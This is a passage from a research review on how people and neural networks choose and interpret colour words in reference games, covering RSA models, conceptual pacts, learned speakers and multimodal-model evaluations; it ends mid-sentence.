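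Fang, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning*, asked whether a learner could acquire suitable graded meanings from examples. They trained neural networks on displays of coloured shapes, each paired with the shortest description that identified the target. One speaker learned to produce descriptions directly, while another used a learned model of a listener to choose the most useful description. Both added unnecessary colour words, although the training descriptions contained none, and the speaker with the listener model did so much more often. It added colour most often to ellipses, the shape for which its listener model was most uncertain. The extra words also improved accuracy. When only shape was needed, listeners found the target 87.6% of the time with this speaker's descriptions, compared with 85.3% with the other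 speaker's.

So redundant colour words don't show that speakers ignore the listener. But Degen and colleagues' model still has difficulty explaining why speakers mention the colour of the yellow shirt among other yellow clothes, because "yellow" fits all the distractors as well as it fits the target. The model could include a smaller penalty for using colour words with clothes, but it would then be describing a habit.

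In the bat experiment, the model and the efficiency view make similar predictions. A speaker whose colour word fits only moderately well gains more by adding another feature. To find out whether speakers calculate this gain or follow a rule of thumb, an experimenter would need a case where the rule gives the wrong answer.

### Names that partners have settled on

Habit can also form within a single conversation. In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed that partners who settle on a name for an object are agreeing, for the time being, on how to think of it, an agreement they called a conceptual pact. In their experiments, people who had used a specific word to tell two dogs apart often kept using it when only one dog was left and "dog" would have been enough. The University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* adds that the more firmly speakers had established a name, the more they relied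 on it later, even when it gave more information than the listener needed.

Suppose two partners have several times called a borderline chip "orange" to distinguish it from a clear red one. If a blue chip then replaces the red one, an RSA speaker no longer has a reason to prefer "orange" to "red", but partners who follow precedent would keep saying "orange". Anyone who saw only the later display would wrongly try to explain the name by the chips in it, even though it came from the earlier contrast with the red chip.

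If a yellowish orange chip replaces the red one instead, the old name becomes misleading, because "orange" now fits the distractor better than the target. If speakers simply repeat earlier names, they should still say "orange", and a partner who remembers the name might pick the right chip. But Brennan and Clark's work suggests that most speakers would change the name. When a display contained more than one shoe, people who had been saying "shoe" switched to a narrower name such as "penny loafer".

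Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, found that partners give up agreed names easily. Nine pairs of students, who could not see each other's work, first picked out plastic pieces and then used them to build an animal. A piece they had called "the wrench" in the first stage often became "the leg" in the second, usually without discussion. The odds that a speaker would change a name the partner had accepted were about 2.4 times as high in the second stage. In 16 cases the piece turned out not to fit, and each time the speakers went back to the old name, so they had not forgotten it.

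In a second experiment, the partners rearranged pictures in a sliding puzzle. Moving a picture sometimes revealed another that could have the same name, such as a drawing of a camel after they had agreed to call an abstract shape "the camel". Speakers then added modifiers more often. Whether they treated the new picture as a possible source of confusion did not depend on how much they had negotiated the name or how often they had used it. This seems to conflict with Brennan and Clark's finding that established names persist, but those names were still accurate when they were no longer necessary, so speakers had little to gain by dropping them.

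This evidence suggests that speakers would switch to "red" or a longer phrase such as "the reddish orange one" for the borderline chip when the yellower chip appears. Precedent should matter most when either name would distinguish the borderline chip from the distractors.

If partners do keep "orange", the second account could also explain it, since the boundary they accepted earlier would still apply. The earlier test for carry-over to a new chip could distinguish the two explanations, because a pact about one chip implies nothing about the next. Changing partners may also help, though researchers still debate how far pacts are specific to particular partners. The colour corpus is little help because its players saw new colours from round to round and rarely had an old name to keep.

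## Can context-sensitive naming be learned without explicit reasoning?

Someone who has played many rounds of the colour game might call a chip "orange" when there is a red one beside it because the word has worked in similar displays before. In the RSA model, the speaker instead considers several words and works out which chip a listener would pick on hearing each one. These two processes are hard to tell apart by watching people, because both usually produce the same word. Researchers can use small neural networks to test whether practice could be enough. They control what a network receives as input and what it learns from, so they can leave out all reasoning about a partner and check whether the network's words still change with the distractors.

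In *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016), Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein distinguish two ways of building a context-sensitive speaker. A "direct" system learns from descriptions that people gave in context, so it needs examples of the task it will perform. A "derived" system adds a layer of reasoning to simpler models. Their own system was derived and learned from descriptions collected outside a pragmatic setting, yet human listeners chose correctly more often with its descriptions than with those of earlier systems.

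### A listener without the context and a speaker with it

Monroe and colleagues built both kinds of system for colours in 2017. They split their corpus into three nearly equal parts, for training, tuning and the final test, and kept each pair of players within a single part. They trained two recurrent networks, which process a message one word at a time.

The base listener interprets the message before it has any information about the chips. From the words alone, it computes a point μ in colour space and a matrix Σ that controls how quickly the fit falls off in each direction. Each chip *f* then gets the score

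score(f) = −(f − μ)ᵀ Σ (f − μ),

which is normally highest at μ and falls with distance. Only at this stage does the program compare the three chips, by turning their scores into probabilities. "Orange" therefore always corresponds to the same region of colour space, which makes this network a literal listener with fixed, graded meanings.

The base speaker receives all three colours, with the target last, and produces a message word by word. It has no model of a listener and learns only which words people tended to write for a given target and distractors.

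From these two networks, Monroe and colleagues derived two pragmatic listeners. One uses the full RSA chain, with the base listener as the literal listener. To keep the set of alternatives manageable, the program samples eight messages from the base speaker for each chip and adds the one the human speaker wrote. The other listener simply picks the chip, out of the three, for which the base speaker would have been most likely to produce the message. The table shows how often each system picked the target on the tuning data.

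| Listener | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base listener | 83.30% |
| Base speaker used as a listener | 80.51% |
| Full RSA chain | 83.95% |
| Base listener blended with base speaker | 84.72% |
| Blend of all three | 84.84% |
| People | 90.40% |

On the final test, the base listener scored 85.08%, the full blend 86.98% and people 91.08%. The blend closed about a third of the gap between the base listener and people. Most of its gains came in close and split displays.

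The full RSA chain did reliably better than the base listener, but adding the chain to a blend that already included the base speaker made no significant difference. Much of the improvement therefore came from the base speaker, a network that had learned how people name colours in context. Using this network as a listener still involves a step of reasoning about the speaker, but that speaker need not be modelled as reasoning about a listener.

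### Two messages that the base listener misread

In one display, the target was an ordinary blue, beside a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and the human speaker wrote "blue". The base listener gave the cyan a probability of 91%. The RSA listener's calculation included the other messages the speaker could have written. A speaker who meant the cyan had several that would have worked, such as "light blue" and "brightest". For the ordinary blue, the base speaker's alternatives were "true blue" and "light blue", but the base listener would have picked the cyan for both. The model therefore gave "blue" a probability of 41% as a message for the ordinary blue and 19% as a message for the cyan, so the target's probability was 41 / (41 + 19) = 68%.

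The RSA listener chose the right chip, but it was correcting a mistake in what the base listener had learned. The target was the more typical blue, so a literal listener with better-learned meanings would have chosen it without reasoning about alternatives. The same reasoning can also give too much probability to a distractor that is hard to name, and Monroe and colleagues think this is why the full chain improved so little on the base listener.

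The other message was "drab green not the bluer one". The target was a greyish green, and the distractors were a greyish blue-green and a yellowish green. The base listener assigned the yellowish green a probability of more than 99%, because that colour fits the description very well when judged without the other chips. The RSA listener still assigned it 95%, because it was built on the same context-free interpretation. The base speaker had learned that "drab" suits the greyish green better than the yellowish one in a display like this. When used as a listener, it assigned the target 94%, and the full blend assigned the target 63%.

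A speaker who moves the boundary of "drab" to separate the two greens would use the word in the same way. The network learned the pattern from people's messages, and the pattern doesn't show why people follow it.

### What the speaker learned by imitation

The base speaker's messages also changed with difficulty in most of the ways that people's do. The next table gives its rates in far, split and close displays, in that order, beside those of the pragmatic speaker that Monroe and colleagues derived from the base listener.

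| | Base speaker | Pragmatic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 2.0, 2.8, 3.7 | 2.0, 2.8, 3.7 |
| Messages with a comparative | 3.6%, 8.8%, 13.1% | 4.2%, 9.0%, 13.7% |
| Messages with a superlative | 4.7%, 9.7%, 17.2% | 4.8%, 10.3%, 16.6% |
| Messages with "not" | 4.8%, 8.9%, 13.3% | 4.4%, 8.5%, 14.1% |

Like people, both speakers wrote longer messages and used more comparisons and negation as the colours became more similar. But both speakers used comparatives most in close displays, whereas people use them most in split ones.

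The close match between the columns is weak evidence that reasoning is unnecessary, because the pragmatic speaker chooses among messages sampled from the base speaker and so could not differ much from it. The rates also don't measure whether a message suits its display, since a speaker could use "darker" as often as people do and still use it for the wrong chip.

### Practising with a model of the listener

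If people do reason about listeners, they may not need to do so every time they speak. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, tested whether a speaker could do the demanding reasoning during training and then speak quickly without repeating it. They call this amortising the reasoning, by analogy with spreading the cost of a purchase over years.

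Their amortised speaker has the same design as a speaker that imitates human messages in context, but it learns from a different signal. It produces a message, and a fixed listener network, already trained on human messages, estimates how likely each chip is to be the target. Training then reduces

loss = −log L₀(target | message) + cost(message).

The first term is small when the listener is confident of the right chip, and the second grows with the length of the message. Together they resemble the RSA speaker's formula without the sum over alternative messages, so the speaker never compares one message with another, even during training. Because the program can inspect the listener network, it can work out how each word affected the listener's estimate and adjust the speaker accordingly.

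On the colour corpus, White and colleagues tested the speakers with another listener network, trained on separate data. A speaker that received only the target's colour succeeded 67% of the time. The amortised speaker succeeded 94% of the time, more often than people's own messages did with the same listener. Another speaker, trained by trial and error with a reward of 1 if the listener chose correctly and 0 otherwise, failed to learn the colour game. Success or failure alone was apparently too weak a signal for a speaker with no model of its listener.

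Imitation was enough for one context effect. The speaker that copied human messages in context wrote significantly longer messages in close displays than in far ones, and so did the amortised speaker. A speaker that explicitly compared five candidate messages did not, probably because its candidates came from a network that ignored the distractors. (Later papers sometimes credit the effect only to speakers with a pragmatic training goal, but the original results include the imitator.)

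Imitation worked less well in unfamiliar situations. White and colleagues also used a game with coloured shapes, withholding a colour, a shape or certain combinations during training and then using them as targets. The imitator did poorly on these targets, which suggests that it had mostly memorised what people say in particular displays. The amortised speaker came closest to a full RSA model.

No human listener took part in the test that produced the 94% figure. The amortised speaker's messages looked less like ordinary English than the other speakers' did, and White and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would find them creative or unintelligible. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, showed how far a speaker can drift from ordinary English. They used coloured shapes again and gave one speaker a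 vocabulary of 15 items and another about 51,000. The speaker with the large vocabulary succeeded 94% of the time in new games with its training listener, but only 36% of the time with a listener it had not trained with, where guessing would give 33%. Only about 1% of the items it used related to the game's shapes and colours.

The cause was an overconfident listener, which assigned a high probability to one of the pictures even when given a meaningless string. The speaker learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training the speaker with up to 30 listeners at once. Separately trained listeners agree about real descriptions but tend to disagree about nonsense, so the speaker no longer benefits from producing it. With 30 listeners, about 48% of the speaker's vocabulary items belonged to the game.

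### Reasoning while the words are being learned

Reasoning might also matter earlier, when a learner is working out what words mean. McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from omission*, begin with a speaker who calls a chip "dark blue". A literal learner concludes that "dark blue" fits the target better than the distractors. A pragmatic learner can also conclude that "blue" and "dark" each probably fit a distractor too, because otherwise the speaker could have saved effort by using just one of them. In the same way, someone who hears "reddish orange" learns something about the range of plain "orange".

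McDowell and Goodman trained a network to give each pairing of a message and a colour a value between 0 and 1, representing how well the message applies to the colour. They compared training the network to make a literal listener choose correctly with training it to make a full pragmatic listener do so. They repeated the comparison with a harder game, in which each object was a three-by-three grid of colours.

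| Listener during training | Listener during the test | Single colours | Colour grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 86.56% | 54.43% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 86.71% | 54.55% |
| Pragmatic | Pragmatic | 87.71% | 62.00% |

Adding reasoning only at test time made almost no difference, but including it in training improved results by a full point on single colours and by more than seven points on grids. The gain on single colours was larger in close and split displays, and when the network had fewer examples to learn from. So reasoning helped the network learn meanings more than it helped the network use them. People still did better, scoring 93% on the grids.

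Pragmatic training gave words looser meanings, so that each word partly applied to a wide range of colours. This makes sense because a pragmatic listener can narrow a loose meaning to suit the display. The meanings were also smoother. With only 250 examples, literal training produced irregular patches of colour for words such as "red" and "yellow", and pragmatic training evened out many of them. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a general protection against overfitting rather than from any insight into speakers. Adults have heard "orange" and "red" so often that this kind of learning should matter less for those words than for "mauve".

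### Learning human names and then playing for success

The systems described so far mostly produce or interpret phrases. Zhang and colleagues used their NeLLCom-Lex framework to study single words, which is closer to the choice between "orange" and "red". Its speaker is a simple network that receives the CIELAB coordinates of the target and the distractors and outputs one word. Its listener receives the word and the three colours in random order.

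Training has two stages. In the first, supervised learning, the speaker learns to reproduce the words people used in about 12,400 successful one-word rounds of the colour corpus, and the listener learns to pick the targets. In the second, reinforcement learning, the two play together on newly generated displays, without names supplied by people. Both receive a higher reward when the listener assigns more probability to the target. Neither stage explicitly trains the speaker to compare words or simulate the listener.

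Zhang and colleagues measured adaptation with Gualdoni and Boleda's slope, which is −0.008 for people. A more negative slope means that the speaker shifts more strongly towards specific words when a distractor is close.

After supervised learning, speakers that received the distractors' colours had a slope of −0.003, while those that received only the target's colour had a slope of zero. Games did not make the adaptation stronger. On an even mix of far and close displays, the slope was −0.007 before the games and between −0.003 and −0.005 after them, remaining steepest for speakers that had practised only on close displays. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, the slope was −0.008 after supervised learning and −0.004 after games.

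The match with the human slope of −0.008 is less exact than it looks, because the slopes were measured on different displays. Supervised learning alone gave slopes from −0.003 to −0.008 depending on the test displays, and the follow-up included greyish colours that the earlier work had left out. The human slope comes from a different set again. Comparing speakers tested on the same displays is safer, and shows that a speaker can learn to adapt from human examples alone, provided it has access to the distractors.

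Some of this adaptation looks human. People called one chip "green" or "sage" depending on the display. After supervised learning, two network speakers called it "green" in the far display and "olive" in the close one. After playing games on close displays, they still said "green" in the far display but switched to "purple" and "gray" in the close one. For the chip that people called "red" or "mauve", both networks kept "red" in the far display after the games, but in the close display one network said "teal" and the other said "concrete".

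### When colour categories break into pieces

A listener network can learn that its partner uses "teal" for a certain red, so the pair may communicate successfully with words that would confuse a person. Zhang and colleagues compare these private arrangements to conceptual pacts. The follow-up measured the shape of each word's category to study how the arrangements affect the whole vocabulary.

If the category "orange" is convex and includes a reddish orange and a yellowish orange, it must also include every colour on the straight line between them. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that all colour terms are convex, and Gerhard Jäger found support for this in the World Color Survey, a large collection of colour names from many languages. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, measure the degree of convexity of a category X as

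|X| / |ConvexHull(X)|,

where the convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains X. A solid ball scores 1, and a star scores less because its hull includes the gaps between its points. In their experiment, networks learned artificial colour vocabularies of seven words more accurately when the categories were more convex, which may help to explain why human categories have this shape. But convexity is not all that makes a vocabulary human. Emil Carlsson, Devdatt Dubhashi and Terry Regier suggest in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) that it may be necessary without being sufficient.

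The follow-up tested two possible reasons why the networks' colour categories drift away from people's. The first is that a speaker with only one listener can agree on private word meanings with it, so some speakers played with 5 or 30 listeners in turn. The second is that the speaker sees too few examples of rare words, so the researchers repeated these examples during supervised learning until each word had at least 100 or 200. In the table, drift is the average CIELAB distance between a word's typical colour for the network and its typical colour for people.

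| Training | Success in games | Slope | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 87% | −0.008 | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Then games, 1 listener | 94% | −0.004 | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Then games, 30 listeners | 92% | −0.005 | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 1 listener, rare words raised to 200 | 94% | −0.004 | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| 30 listeners, rare words raised to 100 | 92% | −0.005 | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
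| People | – | −0.008 | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

Games made communication more successful, but they more than halved convexity and moved words far from their human meanings. The drift of 40 units is close to the 48 units between the web colours "orangered" and "orange". Convexity was high before the games partly because the vocabulary was small, since a language with a single colour word would be perfectly convex.

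The scattered categories may also explain why the slope became shallower. The informativeness score assumes convex categories, so a word that a network uses for two distant patches of colour scores low even if it identifies the target perfectly in each display. The networks may therefore have adapted to the distractors in ways the slope doesn't measure.

More listeners made the categories more convex, as expected if private arrangements were the problem, but they also reduced the vocabulary and, without extra examples of rare words, increased the drift. A group can evidently agree on convex categories that differ from the human ones. The comparison is imperfect because total play was the same in every condition, so a speaker with 30 listeners had only a thirtieth as much practice with each as a speaker with one.

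Extra examples of rare words gave the networks larger vocabularies and reduced their drift after they had played games. The extra examples improved convexity with several listeners when the researchers raised rare words to 100 examples, but not when they raised them to 200. Zhang and colleagues judge 30 listeners with 100 examples to be the most human-like combination overall. That judgement depends on how much weight one gives to convexity, because the speaker with one listener and 200 examples was closer to people in vocabulary size and average informativeness, and had drifted less.

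### From the same words to the same process

Networks trained only to imitate people's messages changed their words when the distractors changed, even though they had no model of a listener. So a person's switch from "orange" to "red" does not by itself show that they reasoned about the listener at that moment. This removes one argument for the RSA model as a description of what goes on in the speaker's mind and makes the habit account more plausible.

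The networks learned from human messages and may have copied the results of human reasoning, so they don't show that people speak from habit. A trained network's layers may also do something equivalent to comparing words. Zhang and colleagues examined the inside of one speaker network and found that it represented similar colour words, such as "aqua" and "turquoise", in similar ways. But this concerns how words relate to one another and doesn't explain how the network uses the distractors.

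The networks also do not help to decide whether colour words have fixed meanings or boundaries that move with context, because they choose words without evaluating whether a word is true of a chip.

White and colleagues suggest that the RSA model and learned habits can be compatible. Like Goodman and Frank, they take RSA to describe what a good speaker computes rather than the steps involved, and speakers could usually reach that result by habit. White and colleagues add that people might return to slower reasoning in situations where they have had no practice.

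The two processes should therefore lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a speaker finds out that a new partner never uses "orange" and calls everything from red to yellowish orange "red". A speaker who reasons about the listener could immediately stop relying on "red" to separate a red chip from an orange one, and call the orange chip "the yellower red". With only habits formed with ordinary partners, a speaker would keep saying "orange" until it had failed in enough rounds.

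## How multimodal models interpret and produce colour descriptions

Multimodal models are language models that also take images as input. The small networks of the previous section learned colour words from the colour game or similar games, whereas multimodal models learn them from huge collections of pictures and text, little of which relates to reference games. In a typical model, a vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of numerical codes, and a connecting layer passes these to the language model, which writes an answer. An experimenter can test such a model on the colour game without further training by showing it the chips and a speaker's message and asking which chip the speaker meant.

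### Nine open models as listeners

In 2025, Junker and colleagues ran this test on nine models that anyone can download: four versions of LLaVA-NeXT (2024), three of Qwen2-VL (2024) and two of Janus-Pro (2025). The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The test reused games that people had already played. Most came from the colour corpus of Monroe and colleagues. The rest came from McDowell and Goodman's harder game, which used three-by-three colour grids and which people had played 197 times, with 60 rounds each time. For each round, the researchers drew the three patches or grids in one picture, in the order the human listener had seen them. The prompt explained that the speaker was describing one of the three, gave the players' whole conversation as a script, and asked whether the speaker meant the left, middle or right one. A program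 then searched the reply for one of those three words.

The models could read everything the players had written but could not ask questions. This was only a small handicap with patches, where most rounds had one message. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each listener chose correctly; guessing would give 33%.

| Listener | Patches, all | Patches, far | Patches, close | Grids, all | Grids, close |
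|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus 1B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Janus 7B | 68.4 | 83.9 | 56.8 | 39.5 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA 7B | 60.1 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA 13B | 59.4 | 70.0 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA 34B | 80.3 | 93.1 | 70.2 | 37.9 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA 72B | 62.3 | 75.8 | 51.2 | 39.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 2B | 61.9 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 38.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.0 | 94.1 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 43.4 |
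| Qwen 72B | 87.5 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| People | 90.0 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 89.8 |

On patches, Qwen 72B, the largest Qwen model, came within three points of human accuracy. Monroe and colleagues' best listener had scored 86.98% after training on a third of the corpus, though on a different selection of rounds. Qwen 72B did about as well without any training on the game. Similar colours reduced its accuracy about as much as they reduced people's, by 15 points from far to close displays compared with 14. The next best models, Qwen 7B and LLaVA 34B, lost 20 and 23 points.

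Size alone does not explain the differences. LLaVA 72B scored 18 points lower on patches than LLaVA 34B and hardly better than LLaVA 7B. Junker and colleagues point out that the larger LLaVA versions are built on different language models, so they differ in more than size. Qwen also has a different vision encoder from LLaVA and had more training stages, but the study did not vary these features one at a time.

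On grids, eight of the nine models scored 45% or less, and even Qwen 72B scored 26 percentage points below people. LLaVA 34B, which had identified four patches in five, scored barely above chance.

### Short messages with basic colour words

Long or chatty messages might have lowered the models' accuracy, so Junker and colleagues repeated the analysis with dialogues of at most five words, such as "the red one", in which at least a third of the words were basic colour terms. On patches, Qwen 72B scored 90.1% on this subset and people scored 91.6%. In close displays, the model scored 82.5% and people 83.6%.

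The overall scores are slightly inflated because short messages come more often from easy displays. But Janus 7B and Qwen 2B, two of the weaker models, also improved within each condition, gaining four to seven points in far, split and close displays. Five of the nine models still chose correctly in only 53% to 62% of the close rounds in this subset, even though the messages were among the simplest in the game. Shorter messages did not help with grids, where Qwen 72B scored 65.9%.

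### "Orange" and four other items that models got wrong

The opening example of a reddish orange beside a red comes from this study. The speaker wrote "orange" for the middle patch, although the word also fits a redder distractor. The human listener chose correctly, as did Janus 7B, Qwen 2B and Qwen 72B, but all four LLaVA models and Janus 1B chose the patch on the left.

Junker and colleagues published the answers of eight models (all except Qwen 7B) to this item and four others. People chose correctly on all five.

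| Description | Target | Wrong answers from the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Patches: "orange" | Middle | 5, all "left" |
| Patches: a comparative | Right | 8, all "left" |
| Patches: a negation with a graded colour term | Middle | 5 (3 "right", 2 "left") |
| Grids: "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue" | Left | 8, all "right" |
| Grids: "middle tile green (not aqua), lower right purple" | Right | 8 (7 "middle", 1 "left") |

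The researchers picked these items to illustrate failures, so the counts don't show how often models fail on comparatives or negations in general. They don't show which models are better either. Qwen 2B got "orange" right and LLaVA 34B got it wrong, although LLaVA 34B was 18 points better on patches overall.

The wrong answers to "orange" may also be due to the order of the options rather than the word. "Left" was always the first option in the prompt, and Junker and colleagues report that at least some of the models tended to choose it, Janus 1B very often. A model could have answered "left" because it was uncertain between the orange and the red patch, or because it defaulted to the first option. Changing the order of the options, as the researchers suggest, would help to distinguish these causes, as would shuffling the patches and asking again.

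The study's totals don't show how well models handle this kind of item. In many rounds the description fits only one patch, so the listener doesn't need to consider what else the speaker could have said. Junker and colleagues did not separate those rounds from ones where the listener does need to, as with "orange", because the distinction is often unclear.

### Repeating the speaker's "left" or "right"

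A different bias explains many of the errors on grids. In the description "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", "right" refers to a square inside the target grid, not to the grid's position in the row of three, but all eight models answered "right".

Junker and colleagues took the grid dialogues that contained exactly one of the words "left", "middle" and "right", and counted how often each model gave that word as its answer. A listener who understood the descriptions would repeat the word about a third of the time. The four LLaVA models repeated it between 87% and almost 100% of the time, whichever word it was. A model that does this will score close to 33%, however well it understands colour descriptions such as "purplish blue".

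Qwen 72B was much less affected. It repeated "left" 47% of the time, "right" 36% and "middle" 69%. Its accuracy was lowest for dialogues with "middle", at 56%, compared with 71% for "left" and 75% for "right". Junker and colleagues conclude that location words influenced every model, but the evidence is weaker for Janus 1B. It always answered "left" when the dialogue contained "left", but answered "right" only 13% of the time when it contained "right". This looks more like its general preference for "left" than an effect of the location words.

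Presenting all three grids in one picture may have made this confusion more likely, because a model then has to track positions within each grid as well as the positions of the grids. Junker and colleagues suggest giving the model three separate images instead.

### Newer listeners on the colour grids

Much of the gap on grids closed within a year. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave the grid game to three models from 2025: GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL. Each model saw the three grids in one image and read only the speaker's first message. Each model answered five times, and its most frequent answer was scored. The next table gives the models' accuracy on about 480 rounds and people's accuracy on the whole corpus.

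| Listener | All | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53% | 56% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77% | 86% | 75% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 98% | 91% | 87% |
| People | 92% | 97% | 93% | 91% |

The one-point difference between GPT-5-mini and people means little with so few rounds. People also had an advantage, because they played 60 rounds with the same partner and could settle on names for recurring colours, whereas the models handled each round separately. The subset seems slightly easier than the full corpus, since Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored only 71% on all the rounds. That is still higher than its predecessor's 66.5%, though the two studies prompted their models differently.

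In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues tested whether models can tell when they have not understood by instructing them to ask a question whenever they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked in 6% of far displays and 17% of split and close ones. It had been right on only 71% of these items in the first experiment, so its questions mostly concerned items that were hard for it. When it chose a grid instead of asking, it was right 94% of the time.

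Qwen2.5-VL 72B responded with a question more often, in 24% of rounds, but about equally often in easy and hard displays. For instance, when a speaker described a grid with "Middle square is dark purple", the model's response was to question which grid the speaker meant. One of the researchers judged that only 42% of its questions addressed something specific in the description or the grids. The same researcher then answered all 116 questions as a helpful speaker would, but the model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%.

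Some models may have had trouble just reading the grids. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a coloured grid with a key that gave each colour a number, and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. With three colours, GPT-5-mini perfectly copied every three-by-three grid and 97% of six-by-six grids, but no nine-by-nine grids. Qwen3-VL 8B, a later and fairly small Qwen model, copied two-by-two grids perfectly but got only 71% of the squares right in four-by-four grids.

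A display in the grid game has 27 squares, which is more than the 16 that the small Qwen model had trouble copying and fewer than the 36 that GPT-5-mini could usually copy. The comparison is rough because the game uses shades that are much harder to tell apart than the plain colours in the copying task.

### What 2026 models have and have not faced

No one seems to have published a test of a 2026 model on the three-patch colour game. The best published score for a multimodal model on the patches is therefore still 87.5%, from Qwen2-VL 72B, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken on other tasks.

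The closest test of colour itself uses the Farnsworth D-15, in which a person arranges 15 coloured caps in order of hue, with no colour names or speaker involved. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that every leading model in the study ordered the caps as people with normal colour vision do.

The closest evidence from reference games involves pictures of objects rather than colour patches. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) had eight models match human descriptions to pictures of dogs, baskets and tangrams (abstract figures made of simple shapes). The models chose among 12 to 18 pictures, using descriptions from pairs of people who had played the game well. In one condition, the models only read each description and chose a picture. In the others, they could also ask questions, which GPT-5.4 answered in the speaker's role.

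When given a description and not allowed to ask questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 87.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 65.8% and Qwen3-VL 8B 33.6%. Follow-up questions improved the accuracy of seven of the eight models, but only by a few points. When the models received no description and had to find the target by asking yes-or-no questions, all eight did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 56.7%.

People were better listeners than the models overall. Even under the most favourable condition for each set of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed people by about 7 points and GPT-5.5 by about 25, with GPT-5.5 furthest behind on the tangrams. Two leading models from the same year can differ by almost 20 points, so one model's score is a poor guide to the other's. The models also tended to state more confidence in their choices than their accuracy justified.

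Tangrams and baskets are hard partly because, unlike orange and red patches, they lack ready-made names. GPT-5-mini's results on the grids suggest that current models would do well on the patches, but nobody has checked whether they would choose correctly on the few items where "orange" fits two patches.

### Models that describe objects in photographs

A speaker must produce a description, not just choose among three patches as a listener does. The most thorough test of multimodal models as speakers comes from Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025). For *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, they collected 1,485 photographs and marked one object in each. The images covered 50 kinds of object, and about two-thirds contained more than one object of the target's kind. For each target, people wrote three descriptions and spoke two.

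The researchers asked eight models to describe the same objects so that another person could pick them out in the image. They used two sorts of prompt, one of which also asked the model to be as brief as possible. Other people then saw the image without the mark, read a description, and either clicked on the object they thought it described or said that they had found several matches or none.

The table shows how often they found the target for the four most successful models with the ordinary prompt. The last column gives the share of words in successful descriptions that did not help to identify the target.

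| Speaker | All images | Only object of its kind | Others of its kind present | Unhelpful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% | 48% | 90% |
| InternLM-XComposer 7B | 52% | 82% | 38% | 93% |
| LLaVA 34B | 47% | 81% | 29% | 93% |
| LLaVA 13B | 46% | 82% | 29% | 92% |
| People, speaking | 92% | 94% | 92% | 9% |
| People, writing | 89% | 91% | 88% | 7% |

Ma and colleagues identify three failures. The first is that models often don't single out the target. People's descriptions worked almost as well with similar objects nearby, while GPT-4o's success fell by 35 points. GPT-4o's description matched several objects in 24% of all cases, twice as often as it led someone to click on the wrong one. The models evidently recognised the objects but did not pick out what distinguished them from their neighbours.

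The second failure is that the descriptions contain too much. Asking GPT-4o to be brief reduced the share of unhelpful words from 90% to 53%, but its success also fell, from 60% to 52%. Some of what it left out would have helped. In one photograph of a parade, people wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera", while a model asked to be brief wrote "Red fire truck". A colour word like this can be true but useless if the other fire trucks are also red.

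The third failure is in choosing which feature to mention when several would identify the target. The researchers made simple images of two objects in which the target could be described as "the smaller one", "the lighter one", "the left one" or "the square one". They varied how much the two objects differed in each respect. People chose among the four phrases, and the researchers measured the probability that three LLaVA models assigned to each phrase. People were more likely to mention a difference the more obvious it was, but the models' probabilities changed much less. People also tended to prefer "the left one", whereas the models often favoured a feature of the object itself.

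"The lighter one" is the only phrase about colour in this experiment, and the alternatives to it describe size, shape and position rather than another colour. The result is still relevant to borderline chips, because all three accounts of human speakers predict that the contrast with the distractor affects what people say. That contrast had little influence in these models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

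The study also found that common automatic scores are a poor guide to whether people can find the target from a description. With the brief prompt, CogVLM, a model trained to link phrases to image regions, scored best or nearly best on most of these measures, but people found the target from only 34% of its descriptions. Many such scores count the words that a description shares with human ones. In the colour game, a model would get no credit for "red" if the human speaker had written "orange", even if both words would have led the listener to the right chip. CogVLM was not a good substitute for human listeners either, as it agreed with them only about two-thirds of the time.

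### Learning from where a listener looks

Training can change these habits. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, reasoned that a speaker could learn more from watching a listener search than from finding out at the end whether the listener succeeded. They first used almost 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements to train a model to predict where people look, word by word, as they hear a description. They then used this model as an artificial listener to train a speaker, starting from Molmo 7B, an open model from 2024.

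One of their training signals rewards each word for how far it moves the listener's gaze towards the target:
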